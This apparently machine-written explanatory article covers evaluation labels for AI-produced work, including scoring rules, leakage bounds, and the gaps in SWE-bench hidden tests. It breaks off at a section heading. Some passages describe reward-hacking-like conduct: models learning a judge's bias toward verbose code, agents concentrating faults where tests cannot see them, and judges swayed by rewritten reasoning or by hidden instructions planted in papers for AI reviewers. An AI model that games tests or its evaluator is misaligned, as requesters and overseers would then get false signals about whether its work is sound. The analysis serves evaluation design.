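# Designing evaluation labels for AI-produced work when hidden tests are incomplete

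## What is an evaluation label, and who can influence it?

An evaluation label is the recorded verdict on a piece of work, used to compute a payment, a rank or a training reward. The verdict may be a pass or fail, a score, or a finding such as "two weeks late". AI systems now write code, draft plans and recommend actions, and both the buyers of that work and the developers who train the systems need labels for it. In software, the label often comes from hidden tests, automated checks of the finished work that the system cannot see while producing it. Hidden tests take little effort to run, and anyone can repeat them. But they cover only what somebody thought of and could turn into a check, so the label leaves out anything else the buyer wants.

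*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), an unreviewed single-author preprint, describes a requester who wants to migrate a production system, which means moving software in daily use onto a new platform. The requester is the person or organisation that asks for the work and decides whether to use it. In this case, the requester cares about completion time, reliability, security, cost and how easily the move could be reversed. Several advisers compete for the job. An adviser is the AI system, or its provider, whose work someone will score. Each adviser submits a report, meaning everything it hands over: a plan, forecasts for the milestones, claims about past work, supporting evidence and eventually the code.

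Suppose the requester has hidden tests that check that every customer record arrives in the new database and that the main pages load. The tests don't roll the system back after a failure or check for a password left in a configuration file. A migration can therefore pass all of them even if the requester would have refused it on a closer look.

### The decision and the label

In a single call, a language model can read the advisers' reports, choose a provider, judge whether the work succeeded and set the payment. This arrangement is appealing because it is simple, but Della Penna objects that it makes responsibility very hard to trace. A high payment may mean that the adviser knew something useful or that the report persuaded the evaluator.

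Advice is meant to influence the requester's decision. Suppose only one adviser notices that the nightly billing run depends on a file format the new platform does not support. The requester should change the plan in response, but a rule that kept advisers' reports out of the decision to keep the scoring clean would discard that warning. Advisers should not, however, influence the label. In Della Penna's words, the report may be evidence for the decision but "must not write its own answer key". If the same adviser ends its report by stating that the work meets every requirement, and the evaluator relies on that statement, the adviser has helped determine its own score. The requester can then learn little about the migration from the adviser's payment.

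An adviser's report cannot be completely separated from the label used to score it. Only the plan that the requester picks gets carried out, so the advice still determines which work is tested, and the rejected plans may never produce an outcome to score. Della Penna therefore states the separation conditionally. Once the decision is fixed, the adviser's own report must not affect its label by any other route, though the decision itself, the other advisers' reports and outside data may all affect it. The reference label is the one that a procedure announced in advance would give if this condition held, so that the adviser's report could not sway the evaluator. The label that the system actually produces can differ from it.

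Using one model call for the decision and another for the evaluation does not guarantee the separation. The adviser can still influence the evaluation if the evaluating call receives the adviser's report, a summary that the adviser wrote, or a marking scheme that the report can alter. Excluding these inputs may not be enough if both calls use the same model, because they share its biases. Della Penna cites a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that linked language models' preference for their own text to their ability to recognise it. An adviser built on the same model as its judge might benefit from this preference without trying to.

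### What can supply a label

The main questions in Della Penna's design problem are what the label is, who can influence it, and how its imperfections affect incentives. The first matters because "the migration passed the hidden tests" and "the migration was still running without trouble three months later" are different events, and a good forecast of one can be a poor forecast of the other.

Neither event is quite what the requester wants. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the Qwen language model team, treats every computable check as a proxy for human intent. It argues that part of the difficulty is that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes what they left out. For example, the requester in the migration may not realize that rollback matters until a rollback fails.

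Several signals could supply the label or add to it, and each is open to influence from a different side.

- Hidden tests run the migrated system against fixed checks, and their author controls the verdict unless the adviser finds a way to read or alter them.
- An execution trace is the record of the commands, file changes and tool calls by which the adviser produced the work, so the adviser's own conduct generates its contents.
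- The requester's acceptance records the decision to use the work, which is the very decision that the report sets out to sway.
- A later audit examines the work some time after delivery, and its independence depends a good deal on who picks and pays the auditor.
- Other advisers can judge the work or predict how it will fare, although they may be rivals, accomplices or copies of the same model.

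A requester can also combine several signals into one label. A signal is decisive in a given case if its verdict determines the label regardless of the other signals.

### Wrong verdicts and their causes

A false positive is faulty work that the label passes, such as the migration that nobody can roll back. A false negative is sound work that the label fails, for instance because a test demands one exact date format when the requester would have accepted another. Hidden tests produce both kinds of error. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reviews literature describing weak tests that accept suspicious code changes and tests that reject functionally correct ones.

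These terms classify a single verdict and leave its cause open. The cause matters because the remedies have little in common.

Random error is the least harmful defect, because the requester can reduce it by rerunning the test and averaging, and an adviser cannot predict which way the error will fall. Programmers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails in repeated runs on the same code under the same conditions, which is the definition *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) adopts. A slow network can cause this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, needed stable test results to train coding agents, so they kept a task only if its held-out tests gave identical results on three runs. The filter removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software problems. The true share of flaky tasks was probably higher, because a test that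 fails at random one time in twenty still passes three runs in a row about 86% of the time.

Rerunning an evaluation does not remove a fixed bias, which shifts the verdict in the same way for everyone and which advisers can learn. *The Verification Horizon* gives an example from web design, in which the Qwen team used language models to judge web pages from source code and still screenshots. These judges favoured longer code, and the models in training learned to write more and more verbose CSS and JavaScript, the languages that control how a page looks and behaves. The models learned the bias from the many verdicts they received in training, without being told about it or tampering with anything. Another judge scored what happened when a program clicked and scrolled through the page in a live browser. Under that judge, code length stayed stable and the models scored higher on test tasks.

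Separating the decision from the label addresses the problem of the scored party influencing its own label. The clearest evidence of this problem comes from outside AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Independent technical agencies repeated the measurements. Under the existing arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal standard, and many of the false readings were just under it. Audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

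For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. They also had the agencies recheck a random sample of readings, unannounced, and in the second year they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked under both the old and new rules reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the difference was not simply due to honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. The experiment shows that the verdict depended heavily on the terms under which the auditors worked, but it cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because they were introduced together.

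AI evaluators can be influenced too, without payment, by the text they read. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judge models changed their verdicts on AI agents when experimenters rewrote the agents' accounts of their reasoning but left their actions unchanged. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* describes manuscripts in which human authors hid instructions asking AI reviewers for a favourable review.

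Bias and influence are not always easy to separate. A judge that trusts a confident tone has a fixed bias, and an adviser that adopts that tone is influencing the verdict on its own work. A workable test is to hold the work constant and vary only what the adviser says about it. If the verdict changes, the adviser has influence over the label. In the web-design case, the models had to change the code itself to change the verdict.

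### Scoring forecasts and measuring influence

The advisers in the migration submit forecasts as well as code, and the requester would like each of them to state the probability it actually believes. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which doing so gives the highest expected payment. The best-known example is the Brier score. Let *q* be the stated probability that the migration passes, and let *y* be 1 if the label is a pass and 0 if it is a fail. The payment is

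−(*q* − *y*)²

and a requester who dislikes negative payments can add a fixed fee without changing the comparison between reports.

If an adviser believes the chance of a pass is 0.7 and reports 0.7, it loses 0.09 when the migration passes and 0.49 when it fails, for an expected payment of 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. If it reports 0.9 instead, the expected payment falls to 0.7 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × (−0.81) = −0.25. Reporting 0.5 also gives −0.25. In general, a report that differs from the adviser's belief lowers the expected payment by the square of the difference, so the adviser does best by reporting what it believes.

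The Brier score rewards an adviser for honestly reporting how likely it thinks a positive label is, even if the requester cares more about whether the work is sound. Suppose an adviser thinks its migration has a 0.9 chance of passing the hidden tests but only a 0.6 chance of being sound, rollback included. The requester would most like to hear 0.6, but reporting it instead of 0.9 lowers the adviser's expected score from −0.09 to −0.18. The formula also assumes that the adviser cannot influence the label, *y*. If a report can change the verdict used to score it, an adviser may gain by stating a false probability and then helping it come true.

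Measuring how far a report has shifted a verdict requires a distance between two sets of probabilities. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets assign to any one event. If one coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.6, their probabilities differ by 0.1 for heads and by 0.1 for tails, so the distance is 0.1. With more than two outcomes, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If one evaluator gives pass, partial and fail with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is again 0.1.

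The measure suits payments because it limits how much the average payment can differ between the two coins. A bet that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails is worth $50 on average with the fair coin and $60 with the other. The $10 gap is the payment range (the highest payment minus the lowest) multiplied by the distance of 0.1. No bet with a payment range of $100 can have a larger gap between these two coins.

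Leakage, written ε, is the largest total variation distance between the label actually used and the reference label, across all the reports an adviser might submit, with the decision held fixed. If the announced procedure would pass a borderline migration 50% of the time, but the working evaluator passes it 60% of the time after reading the adviser's confident summary, leakage is at least 0.1. Della Penna's definition also counts any consistent bias in the working evaluator relative to the announced procedure, even if no report caused it, because an adviser can learn that bias and exploit it.

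Faults in the announced procedure do not count as leakage. If the requester announces that the hidden tests will determine the label, and no test covers rollback, then the reference label ignores rollback too. An evaluator that applies those tests exactly as announced has zero leakage and will pass every migration whose only fault is that it can't be rolled back. Della Penna states that keeping the report out of the label does not make the evaluator correct or fair.

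## How much do hidden tests miss?

The best-studied hidden tests come from repairs that human programmers had already made. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Users of these projects file issues describing bugs or missing features. A contributor answers an issue with a pull request, a proposed code change that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue that a merged pull request resolved. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must write its own patch, or set of code changes. It does not see the tests or the human fix, which is called the gold patch.

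OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that score each patch. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they catch damage to the rest of the program. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

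If these conditions hold, the tests can distinguish the broken code from one particular repair, but they may still accept a different, faulty repair or reject a different, sound one. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a test that is too weak, from the web toolkit Django. The human fix changed the output format of a function that prepares text for display. A second function, which handles web addresses in that text, relied on the old format, so the programmer updated it as well. A coding agent called Trae changed only the first function, and its patch passed because the tests checked only that function's output.

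OpenAI's example of a test that is too strict comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The human fix introduced a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that solves the problem using a different function name fails before the tests check its behavior.

OpenAI tried to remove such cases in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and 500 that passed the review became SWE-bench Verified. Most of the evidence about how far hidden tests can be trusted comes from these 500 problems.

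### Faulty patches that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, collected the 877 passing patches that three coding agents had produced on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request modified, so they first ran all of the project's other tests too. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed a test that the human fix passed. A benchmark can remove this weakness by running all the tests, which takes some extra computing time.

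The project's own tests also have gaps, so Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests meant to pass on either the agent's patch or the human fix and fail on the other. These tests exposed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. Two correct programs may handle a nonsensical input differently, so the researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 had fixed the reported bug but broken something else.

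Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, extrapolating from the certain cases. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be closer to 30%. The range is wide partly because many issues are too vague to show which behaviour the requester wanted, and more tests cannot resolve that ambiguity.

A stronger suite can catch more of the clear faults. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to add tests in two stages. The first stage targeted lines of code connected to the fix that no existing test ran. In the second, the model wrote deliberately wrong versions of the human fix that still passed the tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. Of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, the new suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In a sample of 100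 rejected patches, 47 contained logic errors and 35 fixed the main case but overlooked others.

The tests were no stronger on a harder benchmark. When Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is newer and more difficult than SWE-bench Verified, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

*Probe to Generate* also uses deliberately wrong variants of the human fix. At least one variant passed the original tests in 77% of the 500 tasks. Li and colleagues examined a sample of these tasks and found that the most common reason, in 56% of cases, was that the tests tried too few kinds of input. Their new tests rejected 329 of roughly 3,850 patches from ten agents that had previously passed, or about 8.5%, and lowered the agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points.

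Both papers re-scored Trae running a model called Doubao-Seed-Code, which started at 78.8% in each. Its score fell by 16.6 points under the SWE-ABS tests and by 6.4 under those from *Probe to Generate*. Li and colleagues found gaps in 385 tasks but kept new tests for only 211, so they probably let some faulty patches through. Yu and colleagues found that their first set of new tests demanded incidental details of the human fix in 53 tasks. They corrected those tests by hand, but a strengthened suite can still reject sound work, just as an original one can. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the overturned share from 19.8% to 15.2%.

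Between about a twelfth and a fifth of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified appear to do the wrong thing in a way that a better test could detect. This range excludes the 29.6% from Wang and colleagues because that figure counts differences in behaviour, most of which nobody could classify. *Probe to Generate* nevertheless cites it as a share of incorrect patches.

### What maintainers refuse

A patch can work correctly and still be unacceptable. Staff at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed agents' work on 18 tasks from two large projects. METR (2025) found that the agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because of problems with its test coverage, formatting or general quality.

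In March 2026, METR published a larger study with four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These are three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and said whether they would accept each one or ask for changes. They worked on GitHub, where such projects normally conduct reviews, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

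Reviewers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so METR also asked the maintainers to review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this figure as the ceiling and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the maintainers' scores were 34.9 percentage points below the hidden-test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below them after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the hidden tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

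The gap remains when patches that need only finishing touches count as successes, so fussiness over those touches does not explain it. METR also had each patch rated on its progress towards something the maintainer could merge, and counted every patch rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches reached at least 80%. By this lower standard, the models' scores were again about half their test scores.

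METR sorted the rejected patches by the main reason for rejection. Some did not fix the issue or contained bugs, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed at the core task. GPT-5 was markedly weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. More behavioural tests would not catch a patch whose only defect is that it is hard to read, which is probably a large part of why METR's figure is so much higher than the share of patches that the strengthened suites overturned.

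The review conditions biased the result in more than one direction. The maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the service that automatically runs tests and style checks on each proposed change, although METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. They overlooked missing tests, which favoured the models. Because the issues were old, a maintainer might have recognised a human patch from the project's history. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so the project's standards cannot be separated from that person's.

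METR also cautions that each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise. It expects that better prompting and feedback would resolve many of the complaints, and notes that models newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet might do better. It found that test scores had risen 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but regards this as weak evidence because the result changes with the choice of models. Despite these limits, passing the hidden tests was a poor guide to whether a maintainer would accept these models' patches as submitted.

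### Sound patches that fail

METR also looked briefly for false negatives, which are valid patches that the tests reject. Maintainers reviewed 31 rejected patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that false negatives were rare in these projects.

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified gives a much worse impression. It covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the implementation, as in the pylint case. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description never requested. For example, one task from the mathematics library SymPy came from a pull request that fixed three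 issues, and its tests covered all three even though its description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them. The flawed problems OpenAI found make up about 16% of all 500 tasks, and any flaws in the tasks it did not audit would raise that share. Writing for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated the share at 5% to 10% in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*. They too started from problems that leading agents could not solve, and judged 14 of the 40 they inspected to be invalid. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as flawed.

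OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether it had actually rejected one. The answers can differ because a test that requires an arbitrary function name does no harm if the patch it rejects was wrong anyway. METR's three projects may also have had better tests than the other projects.

Strict tests have a second effect that a count of false negatives does not capture. OpenAI found that models from three developers could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem statements, evidently because they had met them in training. One Django task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which its description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the task recalled the Django version that had introduced the parameter. A pass on such a test may reward a memory of the human fix, while an equally capable system without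 that memory fails. (An agent may also look up the fix during the task, which only a record of its actions would reveal.)

In response, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it retracted the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 of these were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

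There were four kinds of fault: tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that covered too little. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. OpenAI says some tests are too strict because contributors write them to confirm one specific change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and have no reason to allow for other solutions.

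These benchmarks score OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI has some interest in finding that the tests were at fault for failures. The Verified audit could hardly have found anything else, because it examined only problems that a model kept failing. OpenAI's finding of low coverage in SWE-bench Pro goes against that interest and agrees with what Yu and colleagues found there using a different method.

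### Screening tasks before training

A developer with a very large collection of training tasks cannot have five or six engineers audit each one. The Qwen team builds such tasks automatically from pull requests and checks that each set of tests fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. *The Verification Horizon* gives examples of flawed tasks that pass this check. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to a private discussion that the model could not read. Some tests required the output to contain a typing error from the original code.

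The team therefore built a judge, a language model that can explore the code, run commands and read the tests. It checks whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match the instruction. The team measured the judge's precision and recall against the verdicts of human annotators. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds.

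When the judge had worked examples and the human fix to consult, it had 100% precision and 83.1% recall on clarity, and 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall on whether the tests matched the instruction. If a match is the positive verdict, as the measure's name suggests, human annotators considered the tests mismatched in about a quarter of the tasks that the judge labeled as matching.

Access to the human fix involved a trade-off between precision and recall. Without it, both were 78.7% on matching. The team's combined measure favoured the version with the fix, but a designer filtering training data may prefer higher precision, because keeping a mismatched task produces wrong labels every time the model attempts it, while discarding a good task wastes some data.

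*The Verification Horizon* reports that an internal Qwen-Turbo model did better on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench when trained on the filtered tasks than when trained without the filter, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. This evidence comes from only one model, and the benchmarks were themselves test suites built from pull requests. The team also found that low-quality tasks were far more common among those the model never solved. A task that looks too hard may therefore be broken. OpenAI and Epoch AI started with unsolved problems because they suspected the same thing.

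### What a pass is worth

A requester who sees a pass wants to know how likely the work is to be sound. The answer depends on the tests' two error rates and also on how much of the submitted work was sound to begin with. Suppose that 60% of submissions are sound, and that the tests pass 95% of sound work and 30% of faulty work. Out of 100 submissions, 57 are sound and pass, and 12 are faulty and pass. The probability that a passing submission is sound is therefore

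0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.57 / 0.69 ≈ 0.83

or about 83%. With the same tests and a different mix of submissions, the figure changes a great deal.

| Share of submissions that are sound | Share that pass | Passing work that is sound | Failing work that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 93% | 22% |
| 60% | 69% | 83% | 10% |
| 40% | 56% | 68% | 5% |
| 20% | 43% | 44% | 2% |
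| 10% | 36.5% | 26% | 1% |

When fewer than 24% of submissions are sound, a passing one is more likely to be faulty than sound. This can happen when the tasks are hard, the adviser is weak, or the requester lets the adviser keep submitting until something passes. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being sound, the first one to pass is sound only about a quarter of the time, however many failures came before it.

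The 30% in the example is an assumption, but the studies of strengthened tests suggest that it is realistic. Trae's patches originally failed on 21.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Yu and colleagues overturned passes on another 16.6%. If all of these patches were faulty, the original tests passed 16.6 out of every 37.8 faulty patches, or 44%. The same calculation with the results from *Probe to Generate* gives 23%. Both figures are much higher than the share of passing patches that each study overturned, because most passing patches are sound and these figures exclude them. If some of the patches that originally failed were sound, as OpenAI's audit implies, the tests passed an even larger share of the faulty work.

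The two kinds of repair also differ in how much they raise the probability that passing work is sound. In the example with 60% sound work, cutting the share of faulty work that passes from 30% to 15% raises that probability from 83% to 90%. Relaxing the strict tests until all sound work passes, with no change for faulty work, raises it by less than one percentage point. That repair benefits the advisers whose sound work had been failing and the requester who would otherwise have rejected it.

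## How do errors in the label change an adviser's incentives?

A requester who knows how often a test suite errs can allow for the errors when interpreting a pass, and the adviser can allow for them when making its report. Suppose the adviser believes that its migration has a 0.6 chance of being sound, and the tests again pass 95% of sound work and 30% of faulty work. If its Brier score is computed from the test result, it gets the best expected score by reporting 0.69, the chance of a pass, rather than 0.6. The harm from such errors depends mostly on what the adviser knows about them and can do about them.

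### Random error at known rates

If the requester knows both error rates, and they are the same for every task, it can correct the payment. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, borrow a method for training machine-learning models on noisy labels. Let S(*q*, sound) and S(*q*, faulty) be the payments that a proper scoring rule would make for a report *q* if the requester could see whether the work was sound. Let e₀ be the share of faulty work that passes and e₁ the share of sound work that fails. The corrected payments are

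after a pass: [(1 − e₀) × S(*q*, sound) − e₁ × S(*q*, faulty)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

after a fail: [(1 − e₁) × S(*q*, faulty) − e₀ × S(*q*, sound)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

In the example, e₀ is 0.30, e₁ is 0.05 and the divisor is 0.65. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.6 would earn −0.16 on sound work and −0.36 on faulty work. The corrected payments for that report are about −0.145 after a pass and −0.452 after a fail. Sound work passes 95% of the time, so the report earns 0.95 × (−0.145) + 0.05 × (−0.452) ≈ −0.16 on average. Faulty work passes 30% of the time, so the report earns 0.30 × (−0.145) + 0.70 × (−0.452) ≈ −0.36 on average. The test errors cancel on average, and the adviser again does best by reporting 0.6.

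The correction makes payments more variable. The gap between the payments for a pass and a fail grows by a factor of 1/0.65, or about 1.54, and in this example the variance is roughly double what it would be if advisers were scored on the truth. The requester therefore needs about twice as many tasks to measure an adviser's average score with the same precision. The divisor, 0.65 here, approaches zero as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1. When the sum equals 1, sound and faulty work pass equally often, so the label gives no information about whether the work is sound.

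The assumption that error rates are equal across tasks fits hidden tests poorly. Liu and Chen defend it for human judgments with data from several studies, but in SWE-bench Verified, the deliberately wrong fixes in *Probe to Generate* passed the tests on most tasks but not all. Uneven rates do little harm as long as the adviser can't tell which tasks have weak tests, because it can respond only to the average rate.

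Suppose the tests pass 55% of faulty work on half the tasks and 5% on the other half, which still averages 30%. An adviser that knows which kind of task it has, and believes its work has a 0.6 chance of being sound on either kind, expects a pass with probability 0.79 on the first kind and 0.59 on the second. Because the corrected payment uses the 30% average, the adviser's expected payment is highest when it reports about 0.75 on the first kind and 0.45 on the second, instead of the 0.6 it believes.

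An adviser that writes the code can also choose where its faults lie. If it cuts corners only on rollback, which no test covers, all its faulty work passes. Its work then passes 97% of the time, although the chance that it is sound is still 0.6, and the adviser gets the highest corrected payment by claiming certainty. The requester measured the 30% pass rate for faulty work on accidental faults, and that rate stops applying once advisers learn where the tests are weak.

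### Influence over the label

Correcting for error rates also does not protect against an adviser whose report changes the verdict. Della Penna derives how much of this influence a payment scheme can tolerate. As a simple example, suppose the adviser predicts whether a planned migration will pass the hidden tests, and earns 1 if the label matches the prediction and 0 otherwise. The requester has announced that the label will come from the tests, and will run the migration whatever the adviser says.

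After studying the plan, the adviser thinks a fail has probability 0.625. On the reference label, predicting a fail earns 0.625 on average and predicting a pass earns 0.375. The score margin *m*, which is how much more a faithful report earns than the best unfaithful one, is therefore 0.25. The payment range L is 1. The adviser also sells maintenance and expects a contract if it predicts a pass, so its outside interest D is the contract's value, 0.1. Without leakage, predicting a fail is therefore worth 0.15 more to the adviser than predicting a pass.

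Now suppose the label has leakage ε, which can change an average payment by at most Lε. It follows that

actual payment for the faithful report ≥ its payment on the reference label − Lε

actual payment for the unfaithful report ≤ its payment on the reference label + Lε

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the faithful report ahead by at least *m* − 2Lε. The unfaithful report can bring in up to D from outside the score, so faithful reporting remains the adviser's best choice whenever

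*m* > D + 2Lε

If the two reports would lead to different decisions, and so to different outcomes, *m* already includes the effect on the score. If the condition fails, an adviser may still do best by being honest, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

The 2 appears because errors in the label can both lower the payment for honesty and raise the payment for dishonesty. Della Penna shows that no smaller number is enough, using the example of a migration that the announced procedure passes exactly half the time. In that case, either prediction earns 0.5 on the reference label.

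In the first case, the adviser's prediction influences its own label. If the adviser predicts a pass, the evaluator passes the work with probability 0.5 + ε; otherwise, the evaluator follows the announced procedure. Predicting a pass therefore earns 0.5 + ε and predicting a fail earns 0.5, so the adviser gains ε by influencing the label. In the second case, the evaluator has a fixed bias and passes the work with probability 0.5 + ε whatever the adviser predicts. Predicting a pass again earns 0.5 + ε, but predicting a fail earns only 0.5 − ε, so the adviser gains 2ε, the whole allowance, by pandering to the bias.

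A bias that no report caused can therefore distort incentives twice as much as a shift of the same size that the adviser causes. The pandering adviser is arguably just forecasting the actual label correctly, since its report is unfaithful only by the standard of the announced procedure. Della Penna also describes a narrower measure, which counts only the differences that the adviser's own reports can cause. Under that measure, the measured distortion falls to Lε, but the measure can miss an evaluator's drift from the announced procedure.

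With some payments, manipulation gains an adviser much less than the general bound allows. Under the Brier score, an adviser that honestly reports 0.5 on the same migration expects −0.25. If it reports 0.5 + ε and this shifts the chance of a pass to 0.5 + ε, it expects −(0.5 + ε)(0.5 − ε) = −0.25 + ε². The gain is therefore ε². When ε is 0.1, that is 0.01, compared with a bound of 0.2.

This reassurance depends on the adviser's starting belief. At a report of 0.5, the Brier score is the same for a pass and a fail, so a small push on the label gains the adviser almost nothing. An adviser that starts from an honest belief *p* and raises both the label and its report by ε gains ε(2*p* − 1) + ε². With ε = 0.1, the gain is 0.09 at *p* = 0.9 but only 0.01 at *p* = 0.5, so a confident adviser that can persuade the evaluator to be certain gains far more than an undecided adviser does from a push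 of the same size.

### Raising the stakes

A requester worried about the maintenance contract might simply pay more for accuracy. Multiplying every payment by a factor *c* multiplies both *m* and L by *c* and leaves D alone, so the condition becomes

*c* × (*m* − 2Lε) > D

The table applies it to the adviser with *m* = 0.25, D = 0.1 and L = 1.

| Leakage ε | Guaranteed lead on the score, *m* − 2Lε | Larger than D = 0.1? | Payments needed for the guarantee |
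|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes | Current payments are enough |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | No | More than 2 times as large |
| 0.12 | 0.01 | No | More than 10 times as large |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | No | No increase is enough |

Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but they also increase the reward for exploiting the evaluator. The following figures are exact if the evaluator leans towards a pass whatever the adviser says. At ε = 0.1, the honest prediction earns 0.525, while the dishonest one earns 0.575, made up of 0.475 from the score and 0.1 from the contract. Tripling the payments for the score makes honesty the better choice, with 1.575 for the honest prediction and 1.525 for the dishonest one. At ε = 0.15, the dishonest prediction earns more on the score alone, and tripling the payments raises its total advantage from 0.15 to 0.25.

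Even below that point, larger payments may fail because D sometimes grows with them, as Della Penna notes. One example is a vendor hoping for a contract from the same budget. A requester can instead reduce ε by replacing the working label with the reference label in a random share of cases.

Gaps in the hidden tests add nothing to ε when the requester has announced those tests as the procedure, but they count if the requester announces a thorough audit and then runs the cheaper tests instead. An adviser that knows its migration can't be rolled back would certainly fail the audit but has a 30% chance of passing the tests, so ε is at least 0.3. This is well above 0.125, the level at which no price can preserve the guarantee in the example.

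The condition also requires an honest report to have a clearly better expected score than the nearest dishonest one. Under the Brier score, overstating a probability by 0.01 worsens the expected score by only 0.0001, so if an adviser may report any number, the penalty for misreporting can be arbitrarily small. The requester then has to either restrict reports to a few distinct statements or accept ruling out only misstatements above a certain size.

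In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) study the case where reports vary continuously and experts have a stake in the decision. Their example is a city deciding how much to spend on flood barriers after asking climate scientists, some of whom own property nearby or have ties to construction firms. They prove that if the decision responds to the experts' beliefs at all, no finite budget can guarantee a decision free of manipulation. The unavoidable distortion grows with the ratio of the experts' outside interests to the budget.

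Suppose an adviser that exaggerates its probability by *d* gains 0.1 × *d* from the decision and loses *d*² on its Brier score. It does best with *d* = 0.05. Doubling the payments for the Brier score halves the exaggeration to 0.025, and no finite increase brings it to zero.

For one family of decision rules, Wüthrich and colleagues get close to the best achievable result by concentrating payments where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. Consulting more experts also helps, but with a fixed budget it gives each of them less reason to work hard on a forecast. When the outside interest is a bribe from a third party, a large enough budget can eliminate manipulation by making bribery unprofitable.

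### When the requester's own approval rule rewards exaggeration

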